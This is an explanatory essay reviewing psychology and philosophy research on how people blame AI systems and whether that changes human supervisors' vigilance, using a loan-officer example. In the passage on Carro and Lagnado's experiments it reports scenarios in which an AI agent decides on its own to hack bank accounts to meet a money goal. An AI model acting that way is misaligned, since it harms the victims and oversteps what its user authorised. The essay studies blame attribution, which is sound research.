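# Does blaming AI systems change how carefully people supervise them?

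## How could blaming a machine affect the way people watch it?

Banks, hospitals and employers use AI systems to recommend decisions about people, and many of them assign a supervisor to check the recommendations and step in when they are wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk, and note that the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. When such a system makes a harmful mistake, people often put part of the blame on the system. This might make supervisors less careful, because the system will take some of the blame, or more careful, because they become suspicious of it.

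A bank might use an AI system to recommend approving or refusing each loan application, with a loan officer who accepts or overrules the recommendation. Suppose the system records only half of one applicant's income and recommends refusing him a loan he qualifies for. The payslips in his file show his true income, but the officer accepts the recommendation without opening them, and the man loses the house he was about to buy.

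### Blame, responsibility and who pays

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) begins with a larger version of this story. A bank's lending team has been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer insists that she followed the workflow, the vendor replies that its model only recommended outcomes, and the compliance unit cannot find a single act that caused the harm.

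Blame here means a negative moral judgment of an agent for a bad outcome. In everyday speech the word can also be purely causal, as when a hurricane is to blame for destroying a harbour, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014). Philosophers widely hold that only an agent able to reflect, reason and decide how to behave can deserve moral blame, which excludes hurricanes and, on most accounts, computers. People may still blame a computer, and doing so could affect how they supervise it whether or not the blame is deserved.

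*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how people decide whether to blame someone. People notice that an event broke a norm and look for an agent who caused it. If the agent acted intentionally, they weigh the agent's reasons. If not, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event and could have done so. Nobody at the bank meant to refuse a qualified man, so blame for the officer depends on whether she should and could have prevented the refusal. She is an obvious candidate for blame because catching wrong refusals is her job and the payslips were in the file. Anything that makes observers doubt she could have caught the error reduces the blame she receives.

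The presence of a computer may also help her in a cruder way, by giving people something else to blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) returns to a 1996 argument by Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, that computers can become scapegoats because people who have one explanation for an error tend to underestimate the part that humans played in it.

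The effect of blame depends a good deal on whether people direct it at the system or at the company that built it. Malle and his co-authors treat blame as a way for a community to regulate conduct, which works because people lose something when they are criticized. Software has no salary, reputation or career to lose. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Trystan Goetze asks what good it would do to blame a computer. A developer, by contrast, can lose customers, pay damages and assign engineers to fix the fault. Anger at a system sometimes extends to its maker, as it did to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025 when its chatbot Grok issued extremist responses. But somebody who says "I blame the AI" may mean the system or its developer, and only blaming the developer gives anyone a reason to repair the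 system.

The applicant's anger and the manager's verdict both come after the refusal, so neither can change how carefully the officer read his file. Her care depended on expected blame, meaning the blame she thought she or the AI would receive if something went wrong. She may have guessed badly. Blame after a failure can still influence whether anyone fixes the fault, and it teaches the officer and her colleagues what to expect next time.

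Expected blame is easy to confuse with felt responsibility, which is how far a supervisor regards an outcome as hers to answer for. An officer may feel responsible for a decision even if she expects no blame, or expect to lose her job over one that she feels was not her fault. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ask supervisors separate questions about their own responsibility, the system's and the developer's. This is sensible, because holding one party more responsible need not make the others less so. They also hold that a person is morally responsible only if she contributed to the outcome and understood the situation well enough. An officer whose screen hid the payslips could reasonably say that she did not understand the situation well enough.

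A person is accountable when she must explain her conduct to someone who can reward or punish her. Cooper and her co-authors follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes an actor with an enforceable obligation to answer to a "forum", which can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose sanctions. For the loan officer, the forum might be her manager, an internal auditor or a regulator. Goetze points out that an applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons and, if they are poor, complain to her superior. When a computer takes the adviser's place, it may have no way to give him reasons, and he may not know whom to complain to.

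Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people frequently confuse it with responsibility in general. The bank might have to compensate the applicant, while the officer pays nothing but still has to explain herself to her manager. The law can also divide liability between the bank and the developer, which may change how hard each looks for errors. Software companies have often avoided liability altogether through terms of service that deny responsibility for products they own.

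### Checking and correcting

Monitoring is the checking a supervisor does before anyone knows of an error. Researchers measure it by where she looks, what she verifies, how long she takes and how many errors she catches. Gaube's group compares monitoring to detecting a signal. The supervisor gathers cues, such as an income figure that does not match a document, until she has enough evidence to justify stepping in.

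More monitoring is not always better. If the system is nearly always right, an officer who redoes every assessment gains little from it. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, explain that complacency, the usual word for too little monitoring, is generally defined by comparing how often operators check with how often they should. They find it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from a missed error. An officer who glances at one file in fifty has not been diligent just because the other forty-nine happened to be correct. The right rate of checking is hard to determine, and a bank that has never worked it out cannot easily tell a complacent officer from an efficient one.

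Automation bias is the tendency to let automated cues replace one's own search for evidence. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes two kinds of error that it may produce. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. The loan officer would make one if the bank's system failed to mark an inconsistent application for a second look and the officer therefore passed over it. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated instruction that other available evidence contradicts. The wrongful refusal is a commission error because the officer followed the recommendation without checking the payslips, which contradicted it.

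Corrective action covers overriding a wrong output, reporting it, or changing the system or its use so that the error does not recur. Overriding the refusal would have helped one applicant, while reporting that the system misreads payslips of a certain format could help everyone whose employer uses that format. Gaube and her co-authors assign these jobs to different layers of oversight. A real-time layer corrects single outputs, and a systemic layer recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. The feedback loop is the path from noticing an error to correcting it, reporting it and then improving the system. The loop breaks if the officer corrects the decision on her screen but doesn't tell anyone about the error.

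### The suspected chain

The worry about blaming machines comes down to six steps, each of which would have to bring about the next.

1. **Observers blame the AI.** People who hear about the wrongful refusal would have to put some moral blame on the system itself, beyond agreeing that it caused the mistake and beyond blaming its developer. There are reasons to expect this. Nyilasy and colleagues mention public scepticism toward AI and the familiar human tendency to shift fault away from oneself.

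2. **The supervisor therefore expects less blame.** Observers who blame the AI more would have to blame the officer less, and she would have to know or guess that they will. Arithmetic does not guarantee this. A customer furious with a machine can be just as furious with the person who waved its decision through, and the blame may even move from the AI to the human.

3. **The supervisor feels less responsible.** Officers who expect less blame would have to feel less responsible than officers who do identical work and expect more. The work must be identical because of diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of each party's sense of responsibility when several share a task. An officer may feel that the decision was half the system's even in a bank that blames its staff for everything.

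4. **The supervisor checks less.** Officers who feel less responsible would have to open fewer payslips, spend less time on each file or catch fewer wrong recommendations. Skitka's research began from a working assumption of this kind, that operators hand decision-making responsibility to the automation and grow less vigilant. Workload can produce the same behaviour. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. An officer with a queue at her desk may skim the files whoever takes the blame.

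5. **Fewer errors get corrected or reported.** Part of this follows from weaker checking, since the officer cannot override an error she has not seen. But she can also see one and let it pass. Gaube and colleagues count perceived responsibility as part of a supervisor's willingness to intervene, so a loss of it could do damage here even if her checking stayed the same. To find out, researchers would have to count overrides and reports among the errors that supervisors had demonstrably noticed.

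6. **The system improves more slowly.** Developers would have to depend on supervisors' reports and act on them, and systems whose supervisors report less would have to keep their faults for longer. If audits or customers' complaints reveal the same faults, the officer's silence costs little.

An effect shrinks as it passes along a chain this long. Suppose each of the five links were a correlation of 0.3, which psychologists usually call medium-sized, and nothing else connected the two ends. In a simple linear model, the correlation between the first step and the last would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, which is too small for any bank to detect. So evidence that people blame AI systems is, taken alone, very weak evidence that those systems will improve more slowly.

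The later steps can happen without the earlier ones, though. A bank officer may check less because she wrongly believes that people will blame the AI, even if every customer and manager would blame her. Evidence that observers hold supervisors fully to blame would therefore not show that supervisors check as carefully as they should.

### The opposite prediction

Someone who blames the system for the refusal has probably also concluded that it is unreliable. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They observe that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. On this account, blaming the system lowers the officer's trust in it, so she checks its recommendations more closely or stops using it.

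An officer who opens the payslips on every refusal catches more errors and has more to report. One who ignores the system has nothing to report, and her applicants depend on her unaided judgment, with any errors and prejudices it contains. Lee and See call rejecting capable automation "disuse" and relying on automation inappropriately "misuse". In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Losing trust therefore makes an officer a better supervisor if she trusted the system too much, but a worse one if she had judged it about right.

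*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes people who cannot easily tell a bad photograph from a bad prediction and who mistake the model's failures for their own. Assuming the error is theirs keeps them from scrutinizing the model. This hints that blame can direct scrutiny. People who blame the model might scrutinize it more, though that does not strictly follow.

For the prediction to hold, blaming the system would have to reduce trust more than knowing about its error does. Most people would trust the system less after learning that it misread a payslip, even if they didn't blame it. So officers who blame the system would have to distrust it more than officers who know of the same error but blame, say, a colleague who scanned the payslip badly. That distrust would then have to make them check recommendations more carefully and override mainly the wrong ones. An officer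 who overrides every recommendation has stopped using the system, even if she looks like an active supervisor in the records.

People who distrust a system may not check it more carefully. Merritt's group expects people who trust a system more to be more prone to complacency if other factors are equal, which they seldom are. Lee and See say that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it, and that a shortage of time can also affect it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, questions the usual assumption that more trust means less checking, at least for everyday chatbot use. Chatbot users work through many exchanges and can often check a fact quickly against another source, so checking may become a routine that has little to do with trust. The same could be true of a loan officer whose bank requires her to open the payslips before every refusal.

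Both predictions can be true of the same officer. After a scandal over wrongful refusals, she may trust the recommendations less and also feel sure that everyone will blame the software next time. Distrust gives her a reason to open the payslips, but expecting to escape blame removes another. A study that recorded only how much she checked might find no change even if both effects were strong. To separate them, researchers would have to measure her trust and her expected blame separately, and vary one while holding the other constant.

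## When do people blame the AI system itself?

A customer who learns that a bank's software misread his payslips may curse the software without morally blaming it. Malle and colleagues distinguish blame from anger, which people can direct at bad weather or physical pain without having to justify it. Someone who blames an agent is expected to explain to others why the agent deserves it. Irritation alone does not start the suspected chain from blame to changes in supervision.

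### The path to blame

Malle and colleagues call their theory the path model because each judgment determines what people consider next. They wrote it about human wrongdoers, and some of its steps apply to AI systems much better than others do.

People may not even begin to blame an AI system, because the first step in blame is noticing a broken norm, and they can see a malfunction where they would see wrongdoing in a person. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and distinguished functional badness, such as a glitch or a poor answer, from moral badness, the violation of a moral norm. One participant complained that a chatbot sounded very confident about how to jump-start a car but did not give the right way to connect the cables. The participant could have been objecting to a defective product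 or to a machine that bluffs, and only the second objection leads toward blame.

To be blamed, an agent must have caused the event and also be eligible for moral judgment. It is eligible if the norm applies to it because of its role and if it can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. People therefore blame infants little or not at all, and may regard a twelve-year-old murderer as only partly eligible. The bank's system has a role, since its job is to assess applicants accurately. It is much more doubtful that the system understands anything about treating them fairly, and an observer who thinks of it as a tool may look for a human to blame instead.

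People blame an intentional act most when the reasons behind it do not justify it. If an AI system misreads a payslip, there is no intention for people to judge. An AI agent that breaks into bank accounts to reach a financial target does appear to act intentionally, whatever its internal workings.

Blame for an unintended harm depends on whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so, meaning that it could both foresee the harm and stop it. Malle and colleagues expect people to settle the obligation first, because a job title is often enough to establish it, whereas judging capacity takes some knowledge of the agent's skills, tools and opportunities. That knowledge is hard to get for software. The bank's system had the payslips, which suggests that it could have read them correctly, but it couldn't have if its engineers never built it to handle that format, and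 an ordinary customer has no way to tell whether they did.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

People are probably more likely to blame an AI system if they think it has something like a mind. Psychologists call this mind perception, and usually divide it into seeing agency (the capacity to think, plan and decide) and seeing experience (the capacity to feel). According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people see less mind in AI systems than in living things, but how much they see varies with the system's role and the context. Agency would matter because something that plans can intend or foresee harm. Joo argues in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that experience matters too, because an agent needs some grasp of other people's feelings to understand how its actions affect them.

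Joo ran three online studies, with data from January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, to test whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having more of a mind. In the first study, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled African Americans as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with about four more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and three fewer for the company. This correlation doesn't show that perceiving a mind leads to blame, because participants who already wanted to blame the AI might have credited it with a mind to justify the blame.

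The second study, with 163 participants, dealt with that problem by changing how the stories described the AI. Some participants read about Tay, a system that decided the order in which a university's medical workers received COVID-19 vaccines. The story described Tay as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Others read about an unnamed program that did the same job. Describing the AI as a person raised ratings of how much of a mind participants saw in it from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, and ratings of its fault by about two-thirds of a point, also out of 7.

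In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. This time the story also described the programmer, the company and its management team, so participants had others to blame besides the AI. Participants gave the AI more responsibility when it was described as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player with "situational awareness", than when it was described as a plain algorithm. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation. Joo used a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.04. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold, so the second study is better evidence that seeing a mind in an AI causes people to blame it.

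Companies give their chatbots names and personalities, and this probably attracts some blame to the chatbot. But in all three studies, participants blamed the AI less than the humans, even when the AI was Tay or Tony.

The second study is also relevant to the opposite prediction, that blaming a system makes people distrust it and so watch it more closely. Participants blamed Tay more than the unnamed program but trusted the two about equally. If extra blame automatically lowered trust, participants should have trusted Tay less. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a friendly description might have raised trust in Tay enough to hide the loss.

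### When the AI chooses the method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a failure that looks intentional. Fifty people from the UK and the US read about a user who tells an AI system to make money. The system does it by hacking bank accounts, which the user never suggested. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the losses at 68 and the user's at 38. Of their explanations, 26% referred to intent or foreseeability and 20% to the AI's autonomy.

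Two more experiments, each with about 160 participants, used the same crime but varied who made which decisions. In some versions, the human and the AI swapped roles.

| Story | Blame on the AI | Blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI sets its own goal and decides to hack | 73 | 49 |
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 26 | 94 |
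| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |

The AI hacks the accounts in each of the first three stories, but participants blamed it much less when the user had ordered the hacking. In that version, the AI no longer chooses the method and the user intends a crime, and either change could explain the drop from 74 to 47. Participants blamed the AI no more in the second story than in the first, even though it has more independence and seeks money to increase its influence over society.

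The swapped stories help separate the two explanations. A human who hacked accounts on an AI's orders scored 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed a human. Both took orders from someone with criminal intentions, so the other party's guilt cannot explain the gap. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an instruction and an AI as acting under human control. The human also scored higher, 94 to 74, when each chose to commit the crime without being told to. So people can blame an AI less than they would blame a human in the same role, but still blame it more than the human in the same story. Earlier experiments comparing humans with machines gave mixed results, perhaps partly because they made different comparisons.

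In another variation, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, a company that had skipped safety tests which might have revealed the problem. If participants who blamed the AI had really meant its developer, they should have shifted their blame to the company, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In a further version, the researchers split the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool a blame score of 79 and the language model 70, so they evidently did not reserve their blame for the part that did the planning.

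An older study suggests that this willingness to blame a machine is not limited to English speakers. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, analysed answers from 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the others. On a seven-point scale, participants' average rating of the AI pilot's moral responsibility was above the midpoint, although the Japanese average alone did not differ significantly from it. The overall result contrasts with the claim by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who devised the original thought experiment, that people typically balk at the idea of a morally responsible robot.

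Participants in all three countries held the human pilot more responsible than the AI. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations in the US, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany. Kneer and Christen also asked about causal responsibility, immediately before they asked about moral responsibility. Participants answered the two questions differently, so it is less likely that they meant only that the AI had caused the deaths. But all three countries are rich, industrialized democracies, as the researchers concede, and people elsewhere might answer differently.

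### Advice and honest mistakes

A loan officer's AI system only gives advice, and its errors look unintentional. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested how little an AI can do and still be held responsible. Their 746 participants read about a driver with an AI assistant that either spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the drive ended with or without a crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

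After a crash, participants rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active. The active assistant was still 68 points below the driver. When the driver avoided the crash, participants rated the active assistant 86 points higher than they did after a crash, which put it level with the driver. Longin and colleagues describe the active assistant as "praised but not blamed", which gives an officer little reason to expect that her software would take the blame for a wrongful refusal. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated, so people held it partly responsible even without a human-sounding voice.

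The same participants firmly described the assistant as a tool, which is odd because people do not normally hold tools responsible. A follow-up confirmed this with 194 participants, who read the crash story with a device that had no AI. Whether the device was active made no significant difference to how responsible they rated it. A sample that small could miss a modest effect, but the estimated difference was only 14 points. The label "AI" seems to have been enough to make people treat a tool a little like an agent.

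In these stories, other people's machines went wrong. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that put participants in the position of the user instead. In the first, 410 people looked at 15 photographs of mushrooms and decided which to pick, with the help of an AI app that classified each one. For about half of the participants, the app also explained its classifications by highlighting the parts of the photograph that mattered most and showing similar mushrooms. Participants then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous.

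Participants who had seen explanations blamed the AI less, at 3.7 on a seven-point scale against 4.2 for those who had not. This may be because an explanation gives users a chance to notice a mistake, which makes it harder to blame the app for it. If so, users with explanations should also have blamed themselves more, but the difference in self-blame was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 501 people did not reproduce the main result. It tested three kinds of explanation separately, and blame on the AI averaged between 4.5 and 4.6 with explanations and 4.7 without, a difference well within chance. The combination of explanations in the first experiment may have worked better than any single one, or the first result may have been due to chance. This evidence is too weak for a bank to count on explanations to change whom people blame.

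The second experiment is more useful for the reasons people gave. Most did not think anyone had meant to poison the friend, so they argued about obligation and capacity, much as the path model predicts. One blamed the AI because "apparently it must consider even more aspects of these mushrooms". Another accepted blame for not having asked an expert. Participants tended not to think the app had a mind of its own, rating the idea 2.0 out of 5 on average, but they rated its blame at 4.6 out of 7, about the same as their own.

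Among the mushroom pickers, the correlation between seeing a mind in the AI and blaming it was 0.01, which does not fit well with Joo's results. Mara and colleagues still see an indirect link, because people who saw more mind in the app also held it more responsible, and people who held it more responsible blamed it more. But if seeing more mind increased blame much in this way, the two should have been correlated. Perhaps seeing a mind in a system affects blame more when the system seems to have done something immoral, like ranking hospital staff by status, than when it has misidentified a mushroom. The payslip error is more like misidentifying a mushroom.

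Participants who blamed the app more also tended to blame its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. This was by far the strongest correlation between any two targets of blame. People who blame software therefore don't necessarily excuse its developers, at least when they can rate the two separately.

In the most recent study, participants had to think about fault more strictly. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and taught them what counts as legally relevant fault, including a lack of care and foreseeable harm. Each juror then judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, among them a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. An AI system cannot bear fault in American law because it is not a legal person. Before the researchers told the jurors this, 36% assigned the system some fault, while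 nearly two-thirds assigned it none. In the studies where Joo's participants divided up the responsibility, they could not give the AI zero, because the smallest share allowed was 1%.

### Ratings from bystanders

Nearly all of these participants judged a written story about strangers. Even the mushroom pickers, who had used the app, only imagined the poisoning. The stories also left out most of the confusion of a real failure. Carro and Lagnado spelled out what each party had contributed so that participants would not argue about the facts. In real life, a man refused a loan by his bank may not know that an AI system was involved, and if he asks, he will hear the bank's account of the decision.

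The questionnaires also listed the AI as something people could blame. When Banks asked people more open questions about what language models are and how they use them, only about a third mentioned any bad behaviour, most often inaccuracy and intrusiveness. People gave more examples as the questions became more specific. Some of the blame researchers record may therefore exist only because they asked about it.

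Study participants who rate blame on a slider also don't have to defend their ratings. Malle and colleagues argue that people have to be careful about blaming one another in public, because an accusation can do damage and others can demand the grounds for it. If a bank manager tells a regulator that the software was at fault, the regulator can ask why the officer never opened the payslips.

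## Does blaming the AI let its human supervisor off?

Blaming an AI can weaken its supervisor's reason to check its work only if people blame the supervisor less as a result. This is the second step in the suspected chain from blaming AI to less careful supervision.

People who blame an AI need not blame its human supervisor any less, because moral blame has no fixed total. If two motorists race through a village and one of them kills a child, people can blame each as severely as they would blame a lone speeder. Something similar may happen with software, since *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that people blame both developers and users heavily when algorithms do harm.

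Many experiments cannot show whether people blame the human less when they blame the AI more, because researchers often give participants a single slider with the human at one end and the AI at the other. Every point for the AI is automatically one less for the human, so the slider shows who gets the larger share. To find out whether blaming the AI spares the human, researchers have to let people rate the two separately, or measure how they treat the human alone.

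Whether an AI system reduces its supervisor's blame also depends on whom the supervisor is compared with. An officer who uses an AI system may get less blame than one who assesses applications alone, but more than one who shares the work with a human colleague. The first comparison is relevant to a bank that is buying software to help officers who work alone, and the second to a bank that is replacing junior analysts with software.

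### When the human gets less blame

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that blaming a machine reduces blame on a human. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, involved a human and a machine that acted independently and both contributed to a harm on the road, in medicine or in war. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent that had broken a norm more than one that had followed it, whether it was the human or the machine. In the third, blame on one agent lowered blame on the other, again regardless of which was the human.

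That should only partly reassure an officer whose software has plainly misbehaved, because the humans in these stories were not supervising the machines. An officer who accepts a refusal without opening the file has herself broken a norm, and Meier's participants blamed people who did that.

The experiment by Longin and colleagues is closer to her position, because the driver remained in charge of the car. Participants held the driver less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was active. They rated the driver and the assistant separately, so the questionnaire did not force this result.

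People seem to take more blame off the human when the human does less. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared drivers of ordinary cars with users of autonomous ones, and soldiers who fought in person with those who sent robots instead. Participants put more blame on the drivers of ordinary cars and the soldiers who fought in person. They shifted blame to others when the human was less involved in the harm or did not know about the programming that led to it.

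All of these are judgments about stories. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) used an experiment with money at stake to test whether people can hide behind algorithms. The experiment was inspired by a dispute over Lufthansa's fares, which jumped after Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of the German cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

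The researchers brought 149 participants into a university laboratory in six sessions. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles by choosing the pattern that completed a sequence. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another person in the room for 76 participants and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in that session did, and showed everyone a chart of their potential delegate's errors, so nobody had reason to think the algorithm more or less accurate than a person. The computer then drew one of the ten puzzles at random, and the other participant received the bonus if the chosen solver had got it right.

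The participants whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, which was a lot in a session that paid about €13.50 on average. They did this before learning what had happened, by entering an amount for each of four possibilities, and only the amount that matched the real events took effect. These were the average changes to the decision-maker's pay:

| Outcome and type of delegate | Used own answers | Delegated |
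|---|---|---|
| Success, human delegate available | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Success, machine delegate available | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
| Failure, human delegate available | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Failure, machine delegate available | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

Even decision-makers who failed received a small reward on average, so participants showed displeasure mostly by giving less. Those who had delegated to a machine that failed received 44 cents more than those who failed personally, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). When the delegate was human, the difference was 10 cents, which chance could easily explain. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

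The data do not fully support the second half of that conclusion. One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them is not significant. A rough calculation from the published p-values and group sizes gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between 44 cents and 10 cents. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that delegating to a machine softens the consequences of failure, and weak evidence that it softens them more than delegating to a person would.

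About 56% of participants delegated to the machine, compared with 46% who delegated to a person, which is not a significant difference. The number of puzzles participants thought they had got wrong predicted delegation better. So people can be blamed less without acting as if they expected to be. But each participant made the decision only once, whereas a loan officer can watch what happens to colleagues over several years and learn whether blaming the software works.

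The delegators also could not check the machine's answers. They were more like a customer who lets an algorithm manage a relative's savings than an officer who has a file to check.

### When the human absorbs it

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the opposite outcome. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation, even though the operator had limited control over the system. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

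One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it primarily to human error.

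Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had recognized the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them. Elish also points out that, under the rules for certifying autopilots, an autopilot has worked correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the pilot then cannot cope, the failure can only be counted as the pilot's.

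Her third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whom a camera had filmed looking down. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had misidentified the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the automatic braking that came with the car.

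These cases could still fit the idea that people subtract. In each, the public blamed the operators heavily and the machine very little, which is what subtraction would produce if most of the blame had gone to the humans first. Elish's counterexample also fits, because the operators escaped blame when people blamed the machine. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. Its operators had no way of knowing, apart from patients' reports of pain, and the *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "computer mistake".

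Elish offers some reasons for the difference. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The machine had also failed to work as its designers intended, whereas the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 performed as designed. A supervisor is therefore most at risk of blame soon after a well-publicized accident, if the automation worked as specified and she could in principle have stepped in.

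Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, calls this evidence anecdotal and tries to test the idea on people with no stake in the outcome. He starts from the same Uber crash, after which a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service each read about 16 accidents in which a self-driving car handed control to its human driver before crashing. Some drivers had only moments to react, or had to take over in torrential rain. On a scale from 0 (the driver was definitely at fault) to 100 (the AI was definitely at fault), answers averaged 12.5, and no accident averaged above 28.

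It made little difference when participants could blame the people behind the AI instead of the AI itself. When Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers, the average was again about 12.5, and with the company that created it, 15.4. Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability, and pointed to the driver every time. Avery calls the pattern "fumble bias", after the American football term for dropping the ball.

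People might blame the driver only because they always blame whoever acts last. Avery's second experiment tested this with a case that resembles the bank's. A judge follows a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man, although $5,000 would have been more usual. The man cannot pay and stays in jail until prosecutors drop the charges, and auditors later suspect racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert. The average rating was 46.8 with the human expert and 37.6 with the AI, on a scale where 50 meant equal fault and lower numbers meant more fault for the judge.

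Participants therefore assigned the judge a larger share of the fault for trusting a machine than for trusting a person. They had read that judges hardly ever departed from the AI's recommendations, but they did not excuse this judge on those grounds, which should worry a loan officer who usually follows an AI's recommendations. However, they had also read that the judge was ultimately responsible and had to review every case. They might have blamed a supervisor less in a workplace with vaguer rules.

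In another experiment on cars, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, a human and a machine shared the driving of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants reduced the machine's blame. A supervisor who misses an AI's mistake is usually in this last situation, because both have made errors.

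In one study, 250 people read about a partly automated car that suddenly asked its driver to take over, then crashed when the driver failed to do so. In some versions the driver had been using the entertainment system, and in others the driver's mind had wandered. Participants recognized that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame the driver less, even when the distraction was unintentional. Nor did they shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. They rated all three on separate scales, so they could have blamed the manufacturer more without blaming the driver less. Many argued that the driver should have been ready for the automation to fail, which is an argument about obligation. Under the path model of blame, the driver's reduced capacity should also have lessened the blame.

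### An AI partner or a human one

A bank that pairs an officer with an AI system may expose her to more blame than one that pairs her with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 1,801 people, all set in a loan department. Participants read that a two-member team had processed loan applications and that an internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake. They did not learn which member had made it. They then divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. Sometimes they imagined being the employee themselves ("you"), and sometimes they judged someone else. The numbers show the average responsibility they gave that employee:

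| Employee and mistake | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| You, discrimination (study 1) | 48 | 41 |
| Someone else, falsified finances (study 2) | 65 | 51 |
| Someone else, wrong file numbers (study 2) | 65 | 54 |
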